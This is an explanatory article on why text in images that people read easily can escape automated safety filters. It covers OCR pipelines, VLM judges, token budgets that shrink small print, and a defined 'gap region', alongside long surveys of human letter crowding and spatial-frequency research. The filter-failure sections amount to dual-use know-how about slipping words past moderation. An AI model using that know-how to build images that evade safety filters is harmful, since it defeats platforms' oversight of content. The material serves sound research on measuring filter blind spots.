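# Text that people can read and safety filters cannot: comparing human and machine visual perception

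## What it means for a person to read an image that a filter cannot

A safety filter is an automated system that allows a piece of content, blocks it, or sends it to a person for review. Social networks run filters on what their users post, and AI companies run them on what users send to a model and what the model produces. Much of this content is text inside pictures, such as screenshots, memes, photographed signs, and scanned pages. To apply a rule about words to such a picture, software must first extract the words from the pixels, and it sometimes fails on text that people read easily. When it fails, the filter lets the picture through unless something else in it breaks a rule.

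### Kinds of filter

A text classifier takes a string of characters and returns a category or a probability. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024), for example, scores both user input and model output for sexually explicit material, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. It cannot process a photographed sentence until another program converts the photograph into text.

That other program is usually optical character recognition (OCR), the automatic transcription of text in images. *Rosetta* (Borisyuk, Gordo and Sivakumar, 2019) describes the system Facebook used to run OCR on the images its users uploaded each day. Passing the transcribed text to a text classifier makes a filter for words in images. *Image Analysis OCR for Data and Content Compliance* (dybe, 2024), a post on a Microsoft blog, explains how the company's compliance product does this for workplace chat and email, and calls text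 in images a former "blind spot" for the staff who monitor those messages. Hive's *OCR Moderation* is a commercial service of the same design.

An image classifier works on the pixels alone and returns a label such as "nudity" or "safe", without transcribing any text. *UnsafeBench* (2024) compared five such classifiers with newer filters based on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. The operator gives the VLM the image with a question or a written policy. *UnsafeBench* still needed a second classifier to sort the answers into safe and unsafe, because one of the VLMs sometimes described the image without classifying it.

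VLM judges have improved since then. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, ran several on 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky. The best reached an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged posts that were harmful with the share of harmful posts that were flagged.) Only about 27 of the posts (2.7 per cent) were harmful, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the difference is large. VLMs can still fail, however. When *SingGuard* (2026) tested moderation models on images with no accompanying text, one well-known VLM filter scored close to zero at spotting weapons.

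Companies tend to combine these kinds of filter. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes language-model checks on the written request, followed by a multimodal "safety reasoning model" that examines any input images and, finally, the generated picture. A Microsoft service runs OCR and analyses the picture, the words in it and any attached text together. According to Majumdar and colleagues, Bluesky automates six of its nine main labels and leaves rudeness, intolerance and threats to human moderators.

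### One image on its way through a VLM filter

Suppose a notice for a village cake sale is printed on A4 paper, with a line of small print at the foot asking visitors to bring their own tins. Someone scans it at 130 dots per inch, producing a 1075 by 1520 pixel image, and posts it on a site whose filter uses one of Anthropic's Claude models as the judge.

Resizing comes first. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, Claude processes images in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and each patch uses one visual token, the unit in which the language part of the model takes in an image. The notice needs 39 columns and 55 rows of patches, or 2,145 tokens, but models on the company's standard tier accept at most 1,568. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* uses a scan of the same size as an example. The software shrinks it to 924 by 1307 pixels and adds a strip of blank padding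 to complete the last row of patches.

The letters are now 14 per cent smaller in pixels, and one patch covers a square of paper about 6 millimetres on a side. In 8-point type, a patch holds roughly four letters across and nearly two lines down. On Anthropic's high-resolution tier, which has a limit of 4,784 tokens, the same scan keeps its full size. Two models from one company can therefore receive different images from the same file. Other developers give the operator more control over this. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and lets the operator choose a level of detail, and Google's *Vision understanding* lists budgets from 70 to 1,120 tokens per image for its Gemma 4 models.

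The patches then go to the VLM's vision encoder, which turns them into numbers. A smaller network, the projector, converts those numbers into the format of the language model's tokens. *Hawkeye* (2026), a project on reading illegible text with VLMs, calls this sequence of encoder, projector and language model the standard recipe. Some models compress the image further. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes turning each two-by-two block of features from the encoder into a single token.

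Small print can vanish at this stage. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) measured the loss inside Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, using a probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts each character from the encoder's numbers alone. The probe was right 82 per cent of the time when the page got 3,796 tokens, 40 per cent at 1,024 tokens, 22 per cent at 400 and 11 per cent at 144, where guessing would be right about 9 per cent of the time. The number of tokens per letter limited how much fine text survived, and extra detail in the pixels did not make up for a shortage. A larger model may preserve more, but any system that caps the number of tokens for a page has fewer per letter when the page contains more text.

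The language model then generates its answer one token at a time, drawing on the image tokens and the prompt. If the prompt asks for a transcription, the model may skip a line where the letters have blurred together or invent something plausible. Anthropic warns of mistakes and invented content when images are low-quality, rotated or very small.

Plenty of filters go straight to the verdict. Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) takes an image, a policy and the question of whether the image violates the policy, and its answer must begin with "Yes" or "No". The filter turns the model's log-likelihoods for those two words, $Y$ and $N$, into a probability of violation:

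$$p = \frac{e^{Y/T} + \alpha}{e^{Y/T} + e^{N/T} + 2\alpha}$$

$T$ and $\alpha$ are constants that the developers choose; a larger value of either pulls the result towards one half. The operator then picks a threshold above which the filter blocks. For the cake sale, $p$ should be close to zero. It would also be close to zero if the model had lost the line about the tins entirely, and the operator could not tell from the output which had happened. *ShieldGemma 2* acknowledges a related limit, that the filter does not cover harm arising from the combination of a picture and the text laid over it.

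### Different stimuli

A person holding the notice does not see it as a grid of 924 by 1307 pixels. How large the text appears depends on viewing distance as well as print size, so vision scientists measure text in visual angle, the size of something as the eye sees it, in degrees. A letter of height $h$ at distance $d$ spans an angle of $2\arctan(h/2d)$. At 40 centimetres, a letter 3 millimetres high spans about 0.43 degrees. At 20 centimetres the angle doubles, and at two metres it falls below a tenth of a degree.

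Readers constantly make these adjustments without thinking about them. *How to design font size for older adults*, a review of research on mobile devices, notes that print stays the same height while viewing distance varies, and recommends that researchers record the distance whenever people hold the device themselves. According to *Assessment of newly designed fonts for visual accessibility*, the smallest print a person can read also indicates how far away they could read print of any given size.

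Readers can also move their eyes. Vision is sharpest at the point of gaze and grows coarser with eccentricity, the distance from that point in degrees. Away from the centre, letters also become harder to recognise when similar letters are too close to them, an effect called crowding. A reader copes with both problems by looking straight at the difficult word or, on a phone, by enlarging it.

A VLM can do none of this in a single pass. The file and the operator's settings fix the patch grid in advance, and blank paper gets as many patches per square centimetre as small print. The model does have the advantage of no blurry periphery, unlike people. Some systems allow a closer look. Anthropic, for example, supports zoomed images when Claude operates a computer. A filter that makes only one pass over each post can't look closer.

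The claim that people can read a text is incomplete unless it says how many and under what conditions. Legibility can be measured as the share of readers who correctly transcribe a text under stated viewing conditions. A claim that a model can or cannot read a text should also state the model, the image size and the prompt.

### The gap region

If "reads" means "transcribes correctly", any image with text in it falls into one of four cells.

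| | The model reads it | The model does not read it |
|---|---|---|
| People read it | Ordinary signs, captions and documents | The gap region |
| People do not read it | Text that only the model can read | Text lost to both |

The gap region is the set of image conditions in which people read reliably and a given model does not. It depends on the model's settings as well as the model itself, so an upgrade or a different token budget can change which conditions it includes. Whoever measures the region has to choose and defend a threshold for "reliably", such as nine readers in ten.

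Cohere, which sells language models, gives its customers the rule of thumb that if they have trouble reading the text in an image, the model will too. This excludes only text that people have trouble reading but the model does not. The model may still fail on text that people read comfortably, although the rule is easy to misread as excluding that too, and developers sometimes talk as if no such text existed.

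Text that only the model can read is a separate problem, because it might influence the model without the user's knowledge but conveys no message to people. Requests that a model ought to refuse belong in the upper left cell. If someone photographs such a request in typed form and the model transcribes it perfectly and then complies, the failure is not in how it read the image.

Adversarial perturbations are harder to place. These are slight changes to pixel values, calculated to make a neural network misclassify an image, that a person either does not notice or takes for noise. In the textbook case, a network confidently labels a perturbed photograph of a vase as a cat. These images usually contain no text, but an attacker could perturb a photograph of a word. By the table alone, the result would fall in the gap region, since people read the word and the model does not. The phrase "image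 conditions" excludes it. Conditions such as letter size and contrast can be stated without mentioning a model, and they apply to any word. A perturbation is computed for one picture with the help of some model, and the filter may read the unaltered original correctly, even though it looks the same to a person.

Perturbations that fool machines also affect people slightly, though they are often said not to. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two nearly identical versions of one picture, each perturbed towards a different wrong answer, and asked, for instance, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. When no pixel was changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, participants with unlimited time chose the version that the perturbation predicted on 52 per cent of trials,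 where chance is 50. A neural network that had not been used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3 per cent. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) reported in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that most participants felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

An earlier paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), found such agreement weak and variable, and close to chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answer options. The 2023 design partly addresses this problem, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question. The bias is therefore probably real but tiny. People made few mistakes when asked to classify a single perturbed picture, even at 16 levels, so a perturbation this small is unlikely to stop anyone from reading a sign.

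In *Making MLLMs Blind*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) also distinguish human-readable text that moderation models miss from imperceptible perturbations and from requests that a model should refuse. They separate a model's failure to read such text from a failure to judge it.

### Detecting, transcribing, judging

A filter can miss the text in a picture by failing to detect it, transcribe it or judge it. Suppose a photograph shows a bakery window with "Closed on Tuesday" painted on the glass. Detecting the text means registering that there are letters on the glass, and where. Transcribing it means producing the words "Closed on Tuesday". Judging it means comparing those words with a policy and, in this case, finding nothing wrong. OCR engineers have long separated detection from transcription, and Borisyuk and colleagues treat text detection and text recognition as distinct tasks. Hive returns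 the position of the text along with scores for its content.

The distinction matters because each failure leaves a different trace. If an OCR filter doesn't detect the text, the text classifier receives an empty string, which breaks no rule. If the filter detects the text but can't transcribe it, it still marks a region containing nonsense, which a cautious operator could send to a person. A correct transcription with a wrong verdict points to a fault in the policy or the classifier, which better reading would not fix. Only failures of detection or transcription put an image in the gap region.

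When a VLM answers yes or no, a tester cannot tell these cases apart from the answer alone. The tester can ask for a transcription separately, but because that is a different prompt, a correct transcription does not prove that the model used the words when it gave its verdict.

### Hard cases

Some pictures contain a word that appears only when the viewer squints or steps back. Under free viewing, people can read the word if enough of them do this unprompted, but they probably can't in a laboratory with a chin rest and a half-second exposure. Whether the picture meets the definition therefore depends on the viewing conditions. For a filter, the relevant conditions are those of its actual audience, for instance people scrolling on a phone at arm's length who can hold it further away.

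Some words become readable only after a hint. Someone who sees only blotches in a picture may see the word "harbour" at once when told it is there. Confirming a suggestion takes much less evidence than transcribing a word. In the omelette experiment, people given two options could respond to a signal that they would never report unprompted. A word that needs a hint therefore falls outside the gap region if the reader sees the picture alone. If a caption in the post supplies the hint, the audience sees that caption too, so a fair comparison also gives it to the model. Asking a model whether the image contains hidden writing is itself a hint, so prompts need checking too.

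The last case is a script that the reader does not know. A person who has never learned Georgian can see every stroke of a Georgian shop sign and still fail to transcribe it. That failure is little evidence about the person's vision, so it makes sense to define legibility over people who read the script. They can read the sign easily, so if a model cannot transcribe it, the sign is in that model's gap region. OpenAI and Cohere both warn of weaker performance on non-Latin scripts, and Hive publishes a list of the languages it supports. The sign's appearance may not be the cause, though. A model trained on little Georgian will also fail on the same word in large, clean print, so a tester has to try the clean version before attributing the failure to the lettering.

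## Crowding: how letter spacing limits human reading

A person who keeps looking at one word on a page can read very little of the rest of the line. The distant words still look like text, but their letters run together. The main cause is crowding by neighbouring letters. *The uncrowded window of object recognition* (Pelli and Tillman, 2008) demonstrates this with a lone "r" on one side of a mark and the word "are" on the other. Someone looking at the mark can easily name the lone "r" but struggles to name the "r" in "are".

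### Crowding, acuity and overlap masking

Acuity is the smallest size at which a person can recognise an object on its own. It can't explain the trouble with "are", because covering the two outer letters with a finger makes the "r" readable again at the same size. According to Pelli and Tillman, the brain recognises an object in two steps, first detecting simple features, such as strokes, and then combining them. In crowding, the first step works, but the brain combines features over too large an area and mixes strokes from several letters. People still notice that something is there, but they have trouble identifying, counting and locating the letters. How the brain combines features remains unknown.

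The two limits also arise in different places. Kurzawski, Qiu and colleagues (2025) write in *Human V4 size predicts crowding distance* that the optics of the eye and the density of cells in the retina set acuity, while crowding must arise in the cortex because it persists when one eye sees the target and the other sees the clutter. They compared brain scans with crowding measurements in 49 adults. People with a larger V4, a mid-level visual area, could fit more uncrowded letters into their visual field (a correlation of 0.65), but the sizes of three earlier visual areas showed no relation to crowding.

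Overlap masking happens when marks lie on top of the target, as when someone draws a line through a word. Unlike crowding, it can make the target disappear. Its reach is also about the same everywhere in the visual field, whereas the reach of crowding grows with distance from the center of gaze. Looking straight at a word can therefore relieve crowding, but it helps much less when another word is printed across the first. Tests that superimpose words, such as those in *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025), are closer to tests of masking than of crowding.

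### The Bouma law

In 1970 the Dutch vision scientist Herman Bouma showed people a letter between two others, away from the point of gaze. He reported that the neighbours interfered when they were closer to the target than roughly half its eccentricity. Researchers now usually express his finding in terms of crowding distance, the centre-to-centre spacing at which recognition among neighbours reaches a set level:

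$$s = b(e + e_0)$$

Here $s$ is the crowding distance and $e$ the eccentricity, both in degrees of visual angle. The slope $b$ is also known as the Bouma factor. The small constant $e_0$ is the eccentricity at which the crowding distance is twice its value at the point of gaze. With $b = 0.2$ and $e_0 = 0.24$, letters need to be about 0.05 degrees apart at the point of gaze, 1.05 degrees apart at an eccentricity of 5 degrees, and 2.05 degrees apart at 10 degrees.

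*Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision* (Strasburger, 2020) explains why it is a mistake to leave the constant out of Bouma's law, as many summaries do. Bouma measured the empty space between letters, which can shrink to zero. The constant is needed when spacing is measured from centre to centre, because that distance can't reach zero without the letters lying on top of one another.

Letter size does not appear in the equation. Pelli and Tillman argue that the crowding distance at a given place in the visual field is the same for striped patches, letters, animals and furniture, and that halving the size of the objects does not change it. However, white letters crowd a black letter much less than other black letters do, and Skoczek, Acton and colleagues (2025), in *Target-flanker similarity alters the spatial profile of visual crowding*, also treat crowding as depending on both similarity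 and spacing. Strasburger adds that extra objects can sometimes reduce crowding if they and the neighbours form a visual group that stands apart from the target. The law works best for a target with a neighbour on each side, such as a letter inside a word.

### Fifty observers, thirteen distances

*The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers* (Kurzawski, Burchell and colleagues, 2023) reports what was then the largest laboratory survey of crowding. Each participant looked at a cross while an eye tracker checked their gaze. After a quarter of a second of steady fixation, three letters appeared for 150 milliseconds, and the participant identified the middle one by choosing from a list of nine letters. The software adjusted the letter spacing from trial to trial to find the distance that gave 70 per cent correct answers.

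The team measured 13 crowding distances twice for each person. Eight came from triplets to the left and right of the cross and above and below it, at 5 and 10 degrees, with the three letters on a line running outward from the point of gaze (the radial direction). Two came from triplets at right angles to that line (the tangential direction). The last three came from digits in a very narrow font, two at 5 degrees and one at the point of gaze, where ordinary letters are too wide to be placed close enough together.

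The simple law, with one slope and one constant for everybody, explained 82 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of crowding distance, with a fitted slope of 0.23. Almost any rising line would explain some of that variance, because crowding distances at 5 degrees are more than ten times those at the point of gaze. But the team also checked the fit on held-out data, and a straight line fitted individual participants even better, explaining 97 per cent of the variance along the right-hand side.

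An enhanced law, with added factors for the side of the visual field, the direction of the neighbours, the font and the observer, explained 94 per cent. It also put numbers on several asymmetries:

| Comparison | Ratio of crowding distances |
|---|---|
| Horizontal midline to vertical midline | 0.62 |
| Below the point of gaze to above it | 0.79 |
| Right of the point of gaze to left | 0.78 |
| Tangential neighbours to radial neighbours | 0.55 |
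| Ordinary test letters to the narrow font | 0.78 |

When people read English, the upcoming words lie along the horizontal midline and to the right, where crowding is weakest. But the letters within a word crowd each other in the radial direction, in which crowding is stronger.

The slope also varied between people, from 0.20 to 0.38 across the 50 participants. Their acuity at the point of gaze was almost uncorrelated with their crowding in the periphery (the average correlation was 0.04), so screening volunteers with a letter chart would not remove this variation from a reading experiment.

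A straight line is only an approximation at large eccentricities. Ten of the participants repeated the test at 20 and 30 degrees, and the slope roughly doubled between 5 and 30 degrees. The straight line is good enough for reading, which depends on the few degrees around the point of gaze.

### Why the published slopes disagree

Much of the gap between Bouma's "roughly half" and the 0.23 reported by Kurzawski and colleagues comes from differences in method. Bouma later gave 0.4 for line segments, and a reanalysis of his 1970 data with a threshold of 75 per cent correct yields 0.35.

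Guessing matters too. If $p$ is the proportion of correct answers and $g$ is the chance of guessing correctly, a common correction for guessing is

$$p^* = \frac{p - g}{1 - g}$$

After correction for guessing, a score of 75 per cent falls to 50 per cent in an experiment with two possible answers, but only to 74 per cent with Bouma's 25 possible letters. The two-choice standard is easier to meet, so letters can sit closer together before performance falls below the threshold, which makes the slope smaller. Kurzawski and colleagues calculate that a slope from a two-choice experiment must be multiplied by 1.33 to match Bouma's standard. Their own slopes must be multiplied by 1.10 to adjust for the number of choices and the threshold, and by another 1.18 because they placed the outer neighbour further from the target than the inner one and reported the smaller distance.

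With these corrections, the slope to the right of the point of gaze is 0.24 in their data, 0.35 in Bouma's, and 0.30 on average across five modern studies. The remaining differences may be due to the targets. Rotated Ts, which look very similar to one another, gave 0.39, while letters in a typewriter font gave 0.23.

Eye movements can distort the slope even more. Kurzawski and colleagues also tested 100 people without an eye tracker. At 5 degrees to the left or right, their average slope was 0.12, against 0.20 with gaze control, and slopes varied much more between people. The likely reason is peeking, where a participant glances at the place where the letters are about to appear. In a simulation with a true slope of 0.30, an observer who always peeked at a single known location had a measured slope of 0.03. The two groups differed in other ways, such as the use of a chin rest, but a model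 in which participants peeked on about half of the trials reproduced the results from the group without a tracker. An online reading test that doesn't account for eye movements could therefore make crowding look much weaker than it is.

### The uncrowded window

Letters in a line of print are about equally far apart, but the spacing a reader needs to identify them grows with eccentricity, the distance from the point of gaze. Beyond a certain eccentricity, the letters are too close together to identify. Pelli and Tillman call the region within that limit the uncrowded window. Readers must move their eyes to read the text outside it.

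The Bouma law gives its size. Take letters 0.3 degrees apart, with $b = 0.2$ and $e_0 = 0.24$, the values that Kurzawski and colleagues found for the horizontal midline and for the constant. The window ends where the crowding distance equals 0.3:

$$0.3 = 0.2(e + 0.24), \qquad e = 1.26$$

Dividing 1.26 degrees by 0.3 gives 4.2, so four letters fit on each side of the letter at the point of gaze, and the window holds nine. Pelli and Tillman report that many observers manage nine letters in a demonstration with the word "uncrowded". The window size is sensitive to the slope, and shrinks to five letters at $b = 0.3$. With Kurzawski and colleagues' separate values for the two sides, the window holds four letters to the right and three to the left.

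For letters a distance $s$ apart, the number that fit on each side is

$$n = \frac{1}{b} - \frac{e_0}{s}$$

rounded down. When $s$ is large the second term almost vanishes, and $n$ approaches $1/b$, which is five here. Bigger print therefore adds very little, because enlarging the text pushes the outer letters further into the periphery. Very small print is another matter:

| Letter spacing (degrees) | Window ends at (degrees) | Letters in the window |
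|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 1.26 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 2.76 | 9 |
| 1.2 | 5.76 | 9 |

Pelli and Tillman use the window to predict reading speed. Readers make about four fixations a second, so someone who takes in nine letters at each would read 36 characters a second, or 360 words a minute at six characters per word including the space. A window of five letters gives 200 words a minute. This calculation fitted data from several studies of typical readers, from six-year-olds to adults. Readers with dyslexia read at less than half the predicted speed, so something other than crowding must also slow them down. *Development of Crowding Distance in Children* (Waugh, Formankiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that crowding distance predicts children's reading performance better than acuity does.

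Much of the evidence linking crowding to reading speed comes from experiments that flash words one at a time in the same place, which removes the need for eye movements. Chiu and Drieghe (2023), in *The role of visual crowding in eye movements during reading*, argue that these results may not apply to natural reading. They cite an eye-tracking study that found only weak correlations between crowding and reading speed, though its sample may have been too small to detect stronger ones. In other eye-tracking work, wider letter spacing shortened fixations but left total reading time about the same.

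In their own first experiment, 36 students read sentences with letters 0.28, 0.35 or 0.42 degrees apart. Wider spacing again led to shorter but more numerous fixations. The window formula gives four letters on each side at all three spacings, which may explain why readers gained so little. The experimenters also replaced a word with a nonsense string until the reader's eyes reached it, to test how much readers process a word before looking at it. The results indicated that both crowding and acuity limit this advance processing. Crowding thus limits what a reader takes in at each fixation, but it is a weaker predictor of how long a whole passage takes to read.

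### Critical print size

Reading speed hardly changes over a wide range of print sizes but falls steeply below a certain size, called the critical print size. Wang, Lin and Guo (2019), in *Visual requirement for Chinese reading with normal vision*, measured it in 30 Chinese graduate students, who read aloud text shown at ten sizes, one English word or one Chinese character at a time. The critical print size was 20.7 minutes of arc (about 0.35 degrees) for English, measured on the height of a lower-case x, and 24.2 minutes (0.40 degrees) for Chinese. Each was 3.4 times the smallest size the students could recognise in that script. English was their second language, so the English figures may not hold exactly for native readers.

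At 40 centimetres, 0.35 degrees corresponds to a lowercase x 2.4 millimetres high, which is larger than in most printed books. People can still read print below this critical size, but more slowly.

When people read a normally spaced text and a widely spaced one from various distances, their speed dropped at the same letter spacing in both, whatever the size of the letters. The window formula shows the same pattern, with few letters lost down to about 0.3 degrees and a rapid loss below that. Researchers, including Pelli, had for years attributed the fall in speed to acuity, but he and Tillman say this was wrong.

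### Crowding in neural networks

The first experiments on crowding in machines predate VLMs and used convolutional networks, which pass the same small filters over every part of an image and then pool neighbouring responses. Though dated, these experiments varied spacing far more systematically than most later work.

Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten even digits and then placed other characters beside them. Accuracy fell as the neighbours came closer and as their number grew. Neighbours similar to the target usually reduced accuracy more, but printed letters with many edges reduced it more than odd digits did, even though odd digits look more like the targets. The digit's position in the image did not affect an ordinary network's accuracy, as expected from its design. According to the paper,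 the images were shrunk from 1,920 to 60 pixels across before entering the ordinary network, leaving each digit less than four pixels wide, so low resolution may have caused some of the loss in accuracy.

A second type of network in the same study sampled the centre of the image more finely than the edges, loosely imitating the eye. One version could recognise a digit in clutter, but only near the centre. Training networks with neighbours present helped when the test images used the same spacing, but when the spacing doubled, accuracy fell below the level for isolated digits. The networks had learned a particular arrangement, not a general ability to ignore clutter.

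Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi (2019), in *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks*, tested three larger networks with a method closer to human experiments. They varied the spacing, size, colour and position of the neighbours. The simplest network identified 97 per cent of single letters but no more than 35 per cent with one neighbour present, and moving the neighbour farther away barely helped. By extrapolation, the neighbour would have stopped interfering only at a distance of 218 pixels, in an image 224 pixels wide. Under Bouma's rule of one half, about 29 pixels would have been enough. The most advanced of the three networks performed much better with neighbours present.

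The networks differed from human vision in other ways too. Giving a neighbour the opposite colour did not consistently reduce crowding, and letter size sometimes mattered. The neighbour nearer the centre of the image interfered more, whereas in people the outer one does. The networks also hardly ever reported a neighbour in place of the target, as people tend to do. As in people, radial neighbours interfered more than tangential ones, but the effect was mild.

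All three networks were trained on single letters at a fixed position, without neighbours. Their failures may be due as much to unfamiliar images as to anything resembling crowding. A current VLM has been trained on vast amounts of ordinary text, in which nearly every letter has neighbours, so these percentages don't predict how it would perform.

Tests on newer models are fewer and less direct. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological experiments for neural networks, includes a ready-made test of crowding and of how additional shapes can reduce it. It notes that standard networks do not explain this reduction. The closest experiment to a spacing test on VLMs is in *Vision language models are blind* (2024), which asked models to name the circled letter in a word. Every model did better with extra space between the letters. Two models with the same vision encoder but language models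 of different sizes scored very differently, which suggests that some of the difficulty lay in extracting the answer from the encoder's output.

*How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) varied font size, line spacing and character spacing in a transcription task. With more space between lines, recognition held up at smaller character sizes. But the results followed the average amount of text per visual token, which is a limit on capacity, whereas human crowding depends on the distance between letters and on where the reader is looking.

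Two other studies from 2026 are related to crowding but did not test it. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 always found a target letter in cluttered displays, even when the letters were blurred into smears a few pixels wide. The clutter stayed the same, so the result shows that the models tolerate blur among many letters but gives no threshold for spacing. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) asked models to read eye charts with 61 symbols. In their slower reasoning modes, GPT reported exactly 61 symbols on 96 per cent of trials, while Grok did so on 26 per cent and typically reported 66. Crowding also causes people to miscount, but the study did not vary spacing, so it cannot show whether the models' errors have a similar cause.

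None of these experiments varies both the target's position in the image and its distance from its neighbours, which would be necessary to estimate a slope like $b$ for a VLM. A model that divides the image into equal patches has no obvious reason to show such a slope, but this would need to be measured.

### From crowding to filter failure

Text belongs in the gap region only if people can read it. Tight letter spacing can make text unreadable to people through crowding, and such text falls outside the region even if networks also fail on it and it gets past a filter.

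Crowding mostly limits what people can read in a single glance. A line of 60 characters holds about seven windows of nine letters, so a reader making four fixations a second gets through it in less than two seconds. People normally read by moving their eyes to look directly at the letters, which would spoil a laboratory measurement of crowding. Eye movements stop helping only when letters are too close together even at the point of gaze, where Kurzawski and colleagues measured an average crowding distance of 0.08 degrees.

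The small print on the cake-sale notice has a letter roughly every 1.5 millimetres. At 40 centimetres, that spacing is 0.21 degrees, well above the crowding limit, and a reader sees about seven letters per fixation. From a little over a metre away, the spacing falls to 0.08 degrees and many people would start failing to read it. A smaller token budget can affect a model's reading, but viewing distance doesn't. Crowding can therefore show where human reading fails, but the model's limit has to be found by testing the model.

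Crowding matters more when people have little time. Someone scrolling quickly past a post may look at only one or two points in it and miss small words elsewhere that anyone who stopped could read easily. A filter's model has no point of gaze and may well transcribe them. The text is outside the gap region while the person is scrolling, but may enter it when they pause, if the model has failed to read it. Pausing helps less for people with strabismic amblyopia, a form of lazy eye, because their crowding is abnormally strong even at the point of gaze. Reports of legibility should therefore include how much time people had and whether they could move their eyes.

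## Spatial frequency: which image detail people and networks use

Even a letter with no neighbours becomes unreadable if blur removes too much of its detail or noise covers it. Vision scientists describe detail by its spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit into a given distance. Any greyscale image is a sum of gratings, striped patterns whose brightness rises and falls smoothly. Broad stripes (low frequencies) carry the overall layout of light and dark, and narrow stripes (high frequencies) carry sharp edges and fine texture. People use only part of this range to recognise a letter. Neural networks that name objects seem to use more of it, so some kinds of noise could make a picture unrecognisable to a network but not to a person.

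### One letter in three units

Take a lower-case "n" in 10-point type. At a reading distance of 40 centimetres it spans about 0.25 degrees, according to Young and Smithson (2014), in *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions on the channel*. If three cycles of a grating fit into the letter, the frequency of that grating is 3 cycles per letter. The other two units follow from it:

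$$f_{\text{degree}} = \frac{f_{\text{letter}}}{s}, \qquad f_{\text{image}} = f_{\text{letter}} \times \frac{W}{w}$$

Here $s$ is the letter's size in degrees, and $W$ and $w$ are the sizes of the image and the letter in pixels. With $s = 0.25$, the grating has 12 cycles per degree. If the letter is 32 pixels across and the image is 224, the same grating has 21 cycles per image.

Only the figure in cycles per degree changes when the reader moves:

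| Viewing distance | Size of the letter (degrees) | 3 cycles per letter, in cycles per degree |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 0.5 | 6 |
| 40 cm | 0.25 | 12 |
| 80 cm | 0.125 | 24 |
| 2 m | 0.05 | 60 |

At two metres the letter is smaller than 5 minutes of arc (0.083 degrees), the approximate limit of acuity given in *Psychophysics of Reading* (Legge, Pelli and colleagues, 1985).

A digital image also has a highest possible frequency, because one cycle needs at least two pixels. A 32-pixel letter can carry up to 16 cycles per letter, and a 6-pixel letter only 3.

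### Critical-band masking

An observer's channel for a recognition task is the band of spatial frequencies they use to do it. Solomon and Pelli (1994), in *The visual filter mediating letter identification*, used critical-band masking, a method from hearing research, to find the channel for letters. Noise interferes with recognition only if it falls within the channel, so an experimenter can locate the channel by varying the noise's spatial frequency and seeing where recognition gets worse.

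The experimenter first measures how well people do without noise, then adds noise from a single band of frequencies, often one octave wide (a doubling of frequency, such as 2 to 4 cycles per letter). The experimenter increases the noise until accuracy drops to a set level, such as 50 per cent, records the noise strength, and repeats the procedure in other bands. The less noise it takes to reach that level, the more the observer depends on that band. If even strong noise has no effect, the observer hardly uses the band. A smooth curve fitted to the results from all the bands gives the centre and width of the channel.

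Experiments with letters often hold the noise constant and vary the letter. Young and Smithson added noise in eight bands, from 1 to 14 cycles per degree, to letters one degree in size. In each band they measured how much extra contrast people needed to name the letter. (Contrast is the difference in brightness between the letter and its background, relative to the background.)

Another approach is to filter the letter, removing some frequencies from it. Hall, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of luminance noise on the object frequencies mediating letter identification*, compared the approaches with three observers, all of them authors of the paper. For letters of about 1.3 degrees, they found:

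| Method | Centre (cycles per letter) | Width (octaves) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered letters, no noise | 2.6 | 0.67 |
| Filtered letters in unfiltered noise | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Unfiltered letters in filtered noise | 3.2 | 2.1 |

The three methods roughly agree on the channel's centre, but their widths differ threefold, so a channel width means little unless the method is also known. For the largest letters, about 5 degrees, unfiltered noise raised the centre by a factor of 1.75, so noise can change which frequencies people use, at least for large letters.

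### The human letter channel

Solomon and Pelli found that people identify letters of a given size through the same filter they use to detect gratings. In their conference slides *Letter identification*, Oruc and Landy note that people use only a narrow band of spatial frequencies, even though every band helps to tell letters apart.

Researchers usually describe the channel as about one octave wide, which is 2.1 to 4.2 cycles per letter when centred on 3. That is towards the narrow end of the published range. Najib Majaj and colleagues (2002) estimated 1.6 octaves, plus or minus 0.7, and Chung, Legge and Tjan (2002), in *Spatial-frequency characteristics of letter identification in central and peripheral vision*, measured 2.4 octaves at the point of gaze with filtered letters.

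The position of the channel depends on the size of the letter. Majaj and colleagues related it to stroke frequency, the average number of lines that a horizontal slice through a letter crosses, divided by the letter's width. As Young and Smithson give the formula, with both frequencies in cycles or strokes per degree:

$$\frac{f_{\text{channel}}}{10} = \left(\frac{f_{\text{stroke}}}{10}\right)^{2/3}$$

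A one-degree letter in the Courier font has 1.57 strokes per degree, which puts the channel at 2.9 cycles per degree and therefore also at 2.9 cycles per letter. The formula gives these values for other sizes:

| Letter size (degrees) | Channel (cycles per degree) | Channel (cycles per letter) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| 16 | 0.46 | 7.3 |

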